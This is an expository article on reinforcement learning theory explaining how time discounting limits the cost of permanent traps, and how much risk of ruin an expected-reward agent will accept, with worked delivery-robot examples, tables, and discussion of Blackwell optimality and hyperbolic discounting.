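# How time discounting decides which irreversible outcomes a learning agent will gamble on

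## Rewards, discounting and states with no way back

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring it the most reward. Engineers have used the method to build game players and robot controllers, and AI companies now use it to train large language models. Most of the theory gives a reward less weight the longer the agent has to wait for it, which is called time discounting. Discounting keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also limits how much any loss can matter, even one that lasts forever. An agent built this way will therefore accept some small risk of permanent ruin in exchange for a gain.

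### The agent and its reward

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines by five parts. The first two are a set of states, such as the positions of a self-driving car or the conditions a patient can be in, and a set of actions. The third is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The fourth is a reward function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state-action pair, and the fifth is the discount factor γ. At each time step, the agent observes its state, picks an action, collects the reward and moves to the next state. Its rule for picking actions is its policy.

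In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions drive the motors in its limbs and wheels. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a set goal. Leike points out that any rewards with a floor and a ceiling can be rescaled and shifted to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the best policies, so requiring that range rules out little.

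Chance affects every transition, so the same policy can produce good runs and bad runs. The agent ranks policies by expected utility, which is the average total reward over all possible runs, weighted by each run's probability. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a case of the general principle of maximising expected utility. Such an agent has no separate dislike of risk, so it values a certain total of 0.5 exactly as much as a coin flip between 0 and 1.

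### The discounted sum and how far it reaches

An agent that runs forever could collect an infinite total reward. A much worse agent could too, and then you couldn't use their totals to tell which is better. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The total becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Discounting also makes the agent prefer to collect rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

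The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the sum by 1−γ therefore gives a total on the same scale as a single reward:

U = (1−γ) Σ γⁿ rₙ

This is normalised utility, which Kosoy (2019) uses in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and newer theory such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps. It is a weighted average of all the rewards the agent will ever get. An agent that earns 0.6 at every step has U = 0.6. A reward of 1 at the current step adds 1−γ to U. The rescaling doesn't change behaviour, because it multiplies every option's value by the same positive number.

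The quantity 1/(1−γ) has a second use. It measures, roughly, how many steps ahead the agent looks, and Chen and colleagues call it the effective horizon. It has a soft edge, and a good third of the weight lies beyond it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* sharpens the idea by fixing a tolerance first and then taking the smallest number of steps after which the remaining weight falls within it. For a tolerance of 1%, that means the first n at which γⁿ is 0.01 or less. For three common values of γ the arithmetic gives:

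| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Share of the weight inside it | Steps until a reward counts half | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | about 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | about 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | about 693 | 4,603 |

A small increase in γ, from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the agent look ten times as far ahead. How far that is in hours or years depends on the length of a step. In Murphy's example, a system that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

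The horizon also stays the same length as the agent ages. At its millionth step, an agent with γ = 0.99 still looks about 100 steps ahead. Leike lists other discount functions for which the horizon's length changes. For instance, if the weight of step t is a power of t, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Everything below assumes a constant γ, which is by far the most common choice.

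### The discount factor as a chance of survival

The same discounted sum can be derived without assuming that the agent is impatient. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) starts from an undiscounted process that breaks down with probability 1−γ at every step, whatever the agent has done, and yields no reward afterwards. The process is still running at step n with probability γⁿ, so a reward rₙ due at that step contributes γⁿrₙ on average. Adding up these contributions gives the discounted sum. The expected lifetime of the process is 1/(1−γ) steps, the same as the effective horizon.

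On this reading, γ can be a fact about a machine. The same paper gives the example of a process with hourly steps that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ¹⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7, which gives a γ of about 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 56 years. The paper concludes that values very close to 1 are right for long-lived engineering systems.

Practitioners often choose γ for reasons other than the chance of survival. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists survival as one of three interpretations of γ, along with a plain preference for early rewards and a way to make learning less noisy. When γ is chosen for the third reason, the lifetime it implies doesn't reflect how long the agent is expected to run. Software that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 behaves as if it would run for ten seconds on average, even if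 its owners plan to run it for years.

There is also little reason to think that a fixed γ matches what people want over long periods. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that researchers adopted it for convenience and that nobody has shown it to be a fit model of human preferences. In the paper's main example, a walker follows a cliff forever along a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. The paper assigns the low path a utility of 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and also assigns utilities to four routes that switch paths. These preferences don't seem irrational. But when rewards in a model with one state per path are fitted to the high path and the four mixed routes, they rank the low path below the middle one, which contradicts the assigned utilities. This happens at every fixed γ. A model with more states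 might avoid the problem, but preferences about irreversible steps are still among the first to cause trouble for the standard setup.

### Regret and traps

Theorists measure how well an agent learns by comparing it with an agent that already knows the environment. Regret is the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the expected utility of the policy the agent follows, and in normalised units it runs from 0 to 1. The comparison has to begin at the first step. Some papers instead compare the agent only with the best it could still have done from the state it had reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has ruined everything then counts as a success, because no action from that point on would have done better.

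A trap is a state that the agent cannot leave, or cannot recover from, and that permanently lowers its long-run reward. Kosoy's example has two states. The agent begins in the first, where action *a* gives a reward of 1 and keeps it there. Action *b* moves it permanently to the second state, where every action gives a reward of 0. The best policy is to choose *a* every time, which gives a utility of 1, while starting with *b* gives a utility of 0.

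A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that hasn't been told which environment it is in can't tell before it acts, because the starting state looks the same in both. If it chooses *b* first with probability q, its regret is at least q in the first environment and at least 1−q in the second. These bounds add up to 1, so the regret is at least one half in at least one of the environments, whatever the algorithm or the choice of γ. The first action reveals which environment the agent is in, but by then it may be too late to use the information.

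Leike credits a version of this example, with the two destinations labelled heaven and hell, to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They say the agent cannot safely ignore an untried action, because it might lead to heaven, and cannot safely try it, because it might lead to hell. What the agent can do about this, and what help it needs, are questions about learning. The important point for the definitions is that a trap differs sharply from an ordinary mistake.

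Kosoy distinguishes traps from recoverable mistakes by letting γ approach 1, so that the agent looks further and further ahead. If a mistake loses the agent five steps of full reward and everything is then as before, the loss in normalised utility is 1−γ⁵. This is 0.41 at γ = 0.9, about 0.05 at 0.99 and 0.005 at 0.999, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. If a trap immediately and permanently cuts the reward from 1 to 0.6, the loss is 0.4 at every γ. In Kosoy's formal definition, an action leads into a trap if some of its loss remains in the limit.

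A short-sighted agent distinguishes poorly between temporary and permanent losses. With the same numbers and γ = 0.9, the five-step setback reduces the discounted return slightly more than the permanent cut does, so an agent that had to choose between them would take the cut.

The worst kind of trap pays the lowest reward on the scale, here 0, forever. Entering one is ruin.

### What ruin costs

Chen and colleagues note that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted sum is always between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The most an agent can lose by entering a trap is all the reward it would otherwise have earned, which is worth at most 1/(1−γ) steps of full reward: 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. In normalised units, the maximum loss is 1. These limits stay the same even if the environment runs for millions of steps and the agent is trapped for all of them.

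The survival reading makes the result less strange. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses as if the process would break down after about 100 steps on average. After a breakdown it would collect 0 forever, just as it does in ruin, so in its calculations falling into a trap today only brings forward an outcome that is coming anyway.

The result requires both bounded rewards and discounting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits, problems in which an action earns a reward but does not change what comes next, and observes that bounding the rewards is enough there to bound the expected regret of any single action. (Its own model allows unbounded rewards, so one bad action can have infinite expected regret.) Bounded rewards are not enough when traps exist, because one action can forfeit every later reward. For an agent that counts all steps equally, that loss grows with the planning horizon,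 without limit. Discounting limits the loss. Measured in steps of reward, the limit rises with γ but stays finite for every γ below 1.

Any fixed gain can outweigh a finite loss if the loss is unlikely enough, because the loss multiplied by its probability is then smaller than the gain. The agent will therefore take some gambles that risk ruin, and how small the probability of ruin must be can be calculated from the sizes of the loss and the gain.

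All of this concerns ruin as measured by the agent's reward. Leike writes of the reward signal that where it "originates does not concern us here", and whatever the signal leaves out does not enter the mathematics either. Plaut and colleagues give a car crash as an example of an irreparable error, since no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for it. But suppose the reward counts only completed trips, and after a crash the car is repaired, returns to the road a few thousand steps later and earns as before. Formally, the crash is then a setback rather than a trap, even if people were hurt. Conversely, a robot with a flat battery that nobody recharges earns 0 forever, which meets the definition of complete ruin even though it harms no one.

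Kosoy discusses a related gap in a later essay, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In standard theory an agent's utility depends only on what it observes, but people care about many things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. A designer who wants an agent to treat some human disaster as ruin has to make the reward fall when the disaster happens and stay low afterwards. Even then, if rewards range from 0 to 1, the disaster can lose the agent no more reward than the flat battery does.

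## How small a chance of ruin the agent will accept

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per step. Its usual route earns a reward of 0.8 per trip. A shortcut along a steep bank earns 1, because the parcel arrives sooner, but on the way back the robot slides into a ditch with probability p. Nobody ever retrieves it, so it earns 0 from the next step on. The robot knows p and must decide whether to take the shortcut.

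### A single offer

Call the ordinary reward r and the extra reward g, so that r = 0.8 and g = 0.2. Assume first that the shortcut is open for one trip only. Staying on the usual route forever is worth

r + γr + γ²r + … = r + γr/(1−γ)

where the first term is the current trip and the second is all later ones. Taking the shortcut pays r + g now, and the robot keeps its later trips only if it stays out of the ditch, which has probability 1−p:

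r + g + (1−p) · γr/(1−γ)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves g − p · γr/(1−γ), the extra reward minus the expected loss of future reward. The robot takes the shortcut when this is positive, which means when p is below

p* = (1−γ)g / (γr)

The acceptance threshold is the largest chance of ruin the agent will accept. For the robot, it is about 2.8% at γ = 0.9, 0.25% at 0.99 and 0.025% at 0.999. If the shortcut carries a 0.1% chance of ending up in the ditch, the robot takes it at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.999.

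The quantity γ/(1−γ) in the formula is the effective horizon minus the current step, and it equals 9, 99 or 999 trips for the three discount factors. The extra reward is worth a quarter of an ordinary trip. At γ = 0.9, the robot therefore risks nine trips' worth of future reward to gain a quarter of one, so it will accept a chance of ruin of up to 0.25/9, or about 2.8%.

The timing of the accident within a trip has little effect on the threshold. If the robot fell on the way out and lost that trip's reward as well, the threshold would drop to 2.4% at γ = 0.9 and would barely change at the two higher values. The discount factor has a much larger effect. At γ = 0.2 or below, the robot would accept any p, even certain ruin, because one trip at full reward is then worth at least as much as an endless series of ordinary ones. At γ = 0.999999 the threshold is one in four million, and it stays above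 zero for every γ below 1.

An agent that maximises expected discounted reward does count unlikely catastrophes, but a modest gain can outweigh them. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) put it more strongly in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, writing that this objective "ignores low probability catastrophic events". They cap the probability of failure separately, so the reward calculation no longer determines how large a chance of failure is acceptable.

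### The same offer at every step

Now suppose the shortcut is open on every trip. It might seem that the threshold should fall, since a robot in the ditch now loses all its future shortcuts too. To check, let V be the value of always taking the shortcut. The robot earns r + g, and with probability 1−p it is back where it started one step later:

V = r + g + γ(1−p)V, so V = (r + g) / (1 − γ(1−p))

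This exceeds r/(1−γ), the value of the usual route, under the same condition as before, when p is below (1−γ)g/(γr). The condition is the same because the shortcut and the usual route are equally good at the threshold, so being able to use the shortcut again adds nothing to what the robot stands to lose.

A robot that takes the shortcut once will take it every time, because after each safe return it faces the same choice with the same future ahead. Its chance of still running after n trips is (1−p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any p above zero, so it is certain to end up in the ditch eventually. The table gives the figures for a robot that accepts a risk exactly at its threshold on every trip.

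| Discount factor γ | Risk per step | Average number of steps until ruin | Chance of ruin within one effective horizon | Chance of ruin within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 36 | 25% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 396 | 22% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.025% | 3,996 | 22% | 22% |

The last column shows that over a fixed number of trips, patience helps, and the robot with γ = 0.999 is much less likely to end up in the ditch. But the risk hardly changes over each robot's effective horizon, the stretch of future that mostly determines its choices. When that horizon becomes ten times as long, the acceptable risk per step becomes about ten times smaller, so the total risk stays almost the same. As γ approaches 1, the chance of ruin within one effective horizon approaches 1−e^(−g/r). This is about 22% in the example, where the shortcut adds a quarter to the reward, and would be 63%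 if the shortcut doubled it.

Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal for an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. They also multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance, but they want the total probability of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to go to zero as the time horizon grows. The risk per step must therefore fall faster than the horizon grows. The acceptance threshold falls only about as fast as the horizon grows, so an agent that takes every gamble up to its threshold doesn't meet this goal, however patient it is.

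Insurance mathematics has a similar result. The field had concentrated on keeping the probability of ruin small until 1957, when Bruno de Finetti proposed that an insurance company should instead maximise the discounted dividends it pays to shareholders before it is ruined. Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu, in *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, note that under the best dividend strategy ruin is "typically certain in the long run". In many versions of the problem, that strategy pays out everything above a fixed level of reserves. Reserves can then never exceed that level, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts them.

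Albrecher and colleagues also point out that the discount rate and the rate of bankruptcy play the same role in the equation, because only their sum enters it. Similarly, in the robot's value V, taking a risk p at every step has the same effect on the value of future rewards as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−p). If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, the robot already faces a 1−γ chance of breaking down per step, and it will accept roughly a quarter more risk for a quarter more reward.

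For a long-lived machine, the added risk can be tiny at each step but add up over time. The process in the earlier example, which has hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, would accept about a one-in-two-million chance of ruin every hour for the same 25% increase in reward. Over the 20 years, that adds up to a chance of between 8 and 9%, on top of the 30% chance that it breaks down anyway.

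The agent takes these gambles knowing the environment and following the best policy for it, so its regret is zero, even in a run that ends in the ditch on the first day. A guarantee of low regret therefore does not rule out ruin, which is certain to happen eventually if the agent keeps facing gambles whose chance of ruin is below its threshold.

### When ruin is near or unavoidable

The robot faces the same p on every trip, but in many problems, such as gambling or running a firm, the danger depends on how much the agent has left. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models an agent that has a running total and enters a permanent catastrophe if that total falls to zero. The reward at each step is the change in the total, and the agent has no built-in risk aversion.

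In one of the paper's examples, the discount factor is 0.95 and the safe action adds 1 to the total. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy is to play safe in the 30 states closest to zero, where a loss would mean ruin, and to take the risky action at higher totals. There, a single loss leaves the agent with something, and it can build the total up again with safe steps. An agent that starts above zero and follows this policy is never ruined. Discounting makes an agent willing to take small enough risks of ruin, but in this environment any gamble that could ruin the agent has a 35% chance of doing so, which is far too high for a gain of this size.

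The opposite happens when every option loses on average. In another example, the safe action subtracts 16 each time, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. Judged by the next step alone, the safe action is better. But in the 16 states closest to zero, the best policy is to gamble, because a safe step leads straight to ruin and the gamble has a 40% chance of postponing it. The penalty for catastrophe is 100,000, but it doesn't deter the agent because catastrophe will come eventually whatever it does. Chen tested 69 settings of this kind, and in all of them the agent gambled when it was closest to catastrophe.

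In the robot's formula, p is also the amount of risk that the gamble adds, because the alternative is a safe route with no risk of ruin. In general, an agent compares the risks of its options. If even its safest option is likely to end in ruin, it has little to protect and can rationally take gambles that would look reckless in a better position.

### Gains that last

The shortcut pays once, while the ditch is forever. Suppose the robot is instead offered an experimental upgrade. With probability p the upgrade destroys it immediately. Otherwise it earns 1 instead of 0.8 on every trip from now on. In normalised utility the upgrade is worth (1−p)(r + g) and staying as it is is worth r, so the robot accepts when p is below

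g / (r + g)

With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 20%. The discount factor cancels because the gain and the loss begin at the same moment and both last forever, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion. A robot with γ = 0.999999 refuses the shortcut at odds of one in a million, but accepts the upgrade with a 19% chance of being destroyed. The discount rate drops out for the same reason in the economic model of growth and extinction risk in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

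Most real gains fall somewhere between one trip and forever. If the upgrade wears off after m trips, the extra reward covers a share 1−γᵐ of the total weight. The threshold formula then stays the same, with g replaced by g(1−γᵐ). For three durations this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Gain lasts 1 step | Gain lasts 100 steps | Gain lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 14% | 20% |
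| 0.999 | 0.025% | 2.3% | 20% |

(The top left figure is 2.4% and not 2.8% because the upgrade, if it fails, also costs the robot the current trip.)

A robot with γ = 0.9 values a gain that lasts 100 trips almost as much as a permanent one, because almost all the weight falls within those trips. A robot with γ = 0.999 places most of the weight beyond the 100th trip, so it demands much better odds before risking ruin for the same gain. The chance of ruin an agent will accept therefore depends on how long the gain lasts compared with the agent's effective horizon. A high γ protects against trading a long future for a short-lived benefit, but it gives no extra protection when the agent expects the benefit to last as long as the harm.

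Like the permanent upgrade, using the shortcut on every trip earns the robot 1 instead of 0.8 for as long as it keeps running. At the threshold, the risk of falling into the ditch reduces the robot's expected discounted reward by exactly 20%, compared with using the shortcut forever without falling in. This is the same percentage as for the permanent upgrade, and it is the same at every γ. Patience did so little to reduce the risk per horizon because repeating a brief gain makes it a lasting one.

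### A constant loss and a vanishing probability

So far the agent has had one γ and one gamble, but learning theorists usually ask what happens as γ approaches 1. Kosoy's forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that can hand decisions to a fallible advisor. In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether the agent should always ask for help if there was always some chance that an action had infinitely negative value. Kosoy replied in 2017 with a general answer for γ approaching 1.

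Kosoy replied that bounded, discounted rewards rule this out. The share of normalised utility lost to a trap stays constant as the horizon grows, so the agent can risk a trap as long as the probability of falling in goes to zero. If the total probability of falling into a trap is q, the risk lowers expected utility by at most q, so the loss goes to zero as q does.

Another reader objected that an agent with any positive chance of entering a trap will lose more and more reward as time goes on. Kosoy agreed that this is true of a single fixed policy. The result, however, concerns a family of policies, with a different one for each horizon. If the total chance of ruin is one divided by the square root of the horizon, for example, it is 1% at a horizon of 10,000 steps, and the agent loses about 100 steps of full reward on average. At a million steps, the chance is 0.1% and the average loss is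 about 1,000 steps. That loss is ten times larger in steps but falls from 1% to 0.1% of the horizon, and normalised regret measures this share.

This guarantees that the risk of traps won't stop the agent from doing nearly as well as the best policy if its horizon is long enough. It doesn't limit the risk at any particular γ. For example, a chance of ruin equal to one divided by the natural logarithm of the horizon also goes to zero, but it is still about 7% at a horizon of a million steps. In the 2019 paper on delegation, Kosoy proves an upper limit on regret that shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of 1−γ, so making the horizon 10,000 times longer reduces that limit only tenfold.

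The loss from traps becomes negligible if the total probability of ruin vanishes, but a vanishing risk at each step doesn't guarantee this. In the repeated shortcut, if the robot always takes gambles at its threshold, its risk per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1, while its chance of ruin within one horizon stays near 22%. It still has no regret, because the higher reward makes up for the risk. An agent may therefore accept a total probability of ruin that doesn't vanish if the gain is large enough. The simplest case is the permanent upgrade, where the threshold is 20% at every γ.

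If a shortcut's p is fixed, a patient enough robot will refuse it. When p is one in a thousand, the robot refuses once γ rises above about 0.996, so it stays on the usual route and never enters the ditch.

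## Why late catastrophes count for less

The robot that slides into the ditch stops earning on its next trip, but many permanent losses take longer to appear. Suppose the shortcut runs through salt water instead, and with probability p the water starts corrosion inside the robot. Nothing can stop the corrosion, but the robot works normally until it fails for good D trips later.

### A loss that starts later

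The robot still gains g at once. It risks every reward from step D onwards, which is worth γᴰr/(1−γ). The gain equals the expected loss when p is

p* = (1−γ)g / (γᴰr)

For D = 1 this is the earlier formula. Each further step of delay divides the threshold by γ, which at γ = 0.99 doubles it about every 69 trips. With r = 0.8 and g = 0.2 as before, the figures are:

| Discount factor γ | Threshold at D = 1 | Threshold at D = 100 | Threshold at D = 300 | Delay from which the robot accepts certain ruin |
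|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8% | any risk | any risk | 36 trips |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 5% | 597 trips |
| 0.999 | 0.025% | 0.028% | 0.034% | 8,290 trips |

At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 597 trips, all the rewards the robot would lose add up to less than 0.2 after discounting, a quarter of the reward for one ordinary trip. It therefore takes the shortcut even if the corrosion is certain. A higher γ increases the delay at which this happens, from 3.6 effective horizons at γ = 0.9 to 8.3 at 0.999, but there is such a delay for every γ below 1.

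If someone unexpectedly offered a repair just before the failure, the same robot would give up as much as 99 trips' worth of reward for it. Earlier, it had accepted that failure in exchange for a quarter of a trip's worth of reward. By its own standard this was not a mistake, because the loss was 597 trips away when it chose.

In the table, the shortcut is open for only one trip. If it stays open, the robot can earn 1 on every trip until it fails, and at γ = 0.99 it accepts certain failure if the failure is at least 161 trips away. With a delay of 161 trips, the trips before the failure carry 80% of the total weight, so earning 1 on each of them is as good as earning 0.8 on every trip.

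### What happens as γ approaches 1

For any fixed delay, a sufficiently patient agent gives ruin almost its full weight. In normalised units, ruin after D steps reduces value by γᴰr, which rises to r as γ approaches 1. A recoverable loss shrinks to zero in the same limit, which is how Kosoy distinguishes mistakes from traps. The highest probability of ruin the agent will accept for a one-off gain therefore also falls to zero.

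One way to describe this limit is to drop discounting and judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. A robot that fails after 597 trips then scores 0, as does one that fails after ten million. An agent that maximises average reward refuses every one-off gain that carries any risk of ruin. It also ignores temporary losses, so a robot that stands idle for a million trips before starting work has the same average as one that starts immediately. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* describes the criterion as poorly suited to practice for this reason, and Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call it "often too asymptotic".

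Several policies can share the best average reward, so theorists use tie-breakers to choose among them. They first pick the policy with the highest bias, which is the total reward it collects along the way relative to that average. If policies also tie on bias, theorists apply further tie-breakers.

The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a neater definition in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ between some value and 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives an expansion of a policy's discounted total for γ near 1. The total is the policy's average reward times the effective horizon, plus its bias, plus terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. When the horizon is long enough, the policy with the higher average reward has the higher discounted total, and bias matters only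 between policies with equal averages.

Blackwell proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The possible values of γ then fall into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy (Pitera and Stettner, 2026, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*). For the ditch with p = 0.1%, there are two segments. The robot takes the shortcut when γ is below about 0.996 and refuses it above that. If the ruin comes 600 trips later, the boundary rises to about 0.998.

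A Blackwell-optimal robot may still risk ruin. It accepts the permanent upgrade at any risk below 20%, because that threshold is the same at every γ.

It can also be hard to know when γ is close enough to 1. In the ditch example, the effective horizon has to exceed roughly g/(pr) trips, which is 250 when p is one in a thousand and 250,000 when p is one in a million. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples where the necessary horizon grows with the number of states n like 2 to the power n/3, which is on the order of a million steps at 60 states. The paper can bound the horizon only by assuming whole-number rewards and transition probabilities with a known common denominator. Without a limit on how small p can be, no single γ is safe for every version of the ditch.

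The Blackwell-optimal choice is the shortcut if p is exactly zero and the usual route if p is even slightly positive. An agent that has to learn p can never confirm that the shortcut is optimal, because no number of safe trips proves that p is zero. Boone and Tuynman analyse a similar case, in which the long-run averages of two policies differ by an unknown amount that may be zero. Their algorithm's chance of recommending the wrong policy approaches zero over time, but in such cases it can never certify that its current recommendation is right. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes traps.

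*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts late success to shorten a language model's reasoning. If γ is too low, the best policy may answer sooner but be right less often. The paper therefore aims for Blackwell optimality, which selects the shortest of the most accurate policies.

### Dangers the agent can't control

Suppose a landslide buries the robot with probability 0.9% on every trip, whichever route it takes. Like the repeated risk of the ditch, this lowers the effective discount factor, so a robot with γ = 0.999 chooses as if γ were 0.999 × 0.991, or about 0.990. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this equivalence between hazard and discounting holds for the value of every policy.

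The landslides raise the threshold for the ditch tenfold, from 0.025% to 0.25%. For corrosion that strikes after 300 trips, they raise it about 150-fold, from 0.034% to 5%. By then the robot will probably be under a landslide anyway, so it has little to lose from rust. (Economists reason similarly when they cite the risk of human extinction as a ground for discounting the future.)

This changes if the robot can prevent the landslides. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a fixed γ may misrepresent the chance of termination when that chance depends on the agent's state or actions. Suppose the robot can build a barrier that stops the landslides for good, but earns nothing while building. Its future is worth about 80 units of reward with the landslides and 800 without them. It would work on the barrier for up to 229 trips, even though the landslides continue until it finishes. It would also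 accept an almost 90% chance of immediate ruin to use a method that otherwise ends the danger at once.

A designer might instead leave the landslides out of the robot's model and set γ to 0.99 to account for them. That robot makes the same choice at the ditch, but it won't spend a single trip on the barrier, because it values its future at 80 with or without the barrier. The agent's model of its environment therefore has to include any hazard that the agent can reduce, by itself or by asking a human for help.

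The robot is also more careful during the landslides if it knows they will end. If it knows they will stop after another 100 trips, its threshold for the ditch is about 0.06%, much closer to the threshold without landslides than to the one with them.

### Discount rates that fall with delay

So far the robot has known the hazard rate exactly. If it doesn't, it has to average the chance of survival over all the rates it considers possible. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, show that if the robot's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean h, a reward k steps away gets the weight 1/(1+hk), which is called hyperbolic discounting. The weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because an agent that survives for a long time was probably in little danger from the start.

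The agent can also revise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe as it survives. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the updated belief. If the agent starts with an average estimate of 1% per step, the estimate falls to 0.5% after 100 steps without a catastrophe and to 0.1% after 900. As the estimate falls, the agent's future becomes more valuable, so it accepts less risk of ruin. It could have foreseen this change from the start, and its plans for any given date stay the same.

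Humans and other animals seem to discount hyperbolically in a different way, by restarting the curve from the present each time they choose. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger offering $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. After 365 days, the second choice is the same as the first.

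The same reversal can happen with ruin. Suppose the robot gives a reward k steps away the weight 1/(1+k)², always counting from the present. The ditch shortcut will open once, on a known date. The highest risk that the robot is willing to take depends on how far away that date is:

| Steps until the shortcut opens | Highest risk of ruin the robot accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 4.5% |
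| 4 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0 | 39% |

From 100 steps away, the extra reward counts for one step, while ruin would remove a long stretch of later steps that each count almost as much. When the shortcut opens, the extra reward has a weight of 1, and all later steps together have a weight of only 0.64. If the shortcut carries a 5% risk of ruin, the robot plans to refuse it until it is five steps away. At four steps, it switches to planning to take the shortcut, although it has learned nothing new. A robot with γ = 0.99 would refuse any risk above 0.25% at every distance.

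An agent is time-inconsistent if its preferences between the same future options can change merely because time passes. In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, Ko and Huh (2026) trace the difference between consistent and inconsistent agents to two properties of the discount weights. First, discounting over a long period gives the same result as discounting over its parts in turn. Second, a weight depends only on the delay, not the date. Only exponential discounting has both properties. The agent that learns from its survival keeps the first, so it is time-consistent, but its policy has to change with age. The robot that restarts its curve keeps the second but loses the first. Standard algorithms fail for this robot because they compute a state's value from the values of the states that follow, which the robot will weight differently when it reaches them.

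In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an agent that can use a new list of discount weights at every age. They show that the agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if each new list is proportional to the original one over the remaining dates. For example, an agent with a fixed retirement date can weight every step before that date equally and still be time-consistent.

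A time-inconsistent agent can do very badly. One example is an agent that counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a single reward or wait for a slightly larger one, and the rewards on offer are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a similar case that ends in catastrophe. A smoker can either go through the unpleasantness of quitting at some point or die painfully on a fixed date. The smoker always plans to quit later and never does.

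Lattimore and Hutter prove that the regret from inconsistent discounting is at most about the sum of the changes between successive lists of weights, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm.

An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best response to them. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable plan of this kind exists, but there may be several with different rewards. In their example, the agent may get 1/2 immediately or 2/3 one step later. Foresight also gives the robot little protection. At 100 steps from the shortcut with the 5% risk, it would like to block the path before it is tempted, but it would give up only about 0.05% of one trip's reward to do so, because even permanent ruin counts for very little at that distance.

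The sum of the weights 1/(1+k) grows without limit, unlike the sum of their squares. For any p above zero, the expected loss from permanent ruin therefore eventually exceeds any fixed gain, so the agent accepts no risk of the ditch. The accepted risk falls very slowly as the horizon grows, and an agent that ignores everything beyond the next million steps still accepts a risk of 1.9%.

Infinite sums also make ordinary comparisons impossible, since earning 0.6 forever and earning 0.8 forever both have infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter therefore allow such weights only in environments where rewards die away, or raise 1+k to a power above 1 so that the sum is finite. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) keeps the weights 1/(1+k) but is mostly limited to tasks that are certain to end, where neither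 the infinite loss nor the infinite value can arise.

### Learning with general discounting and risk aversion

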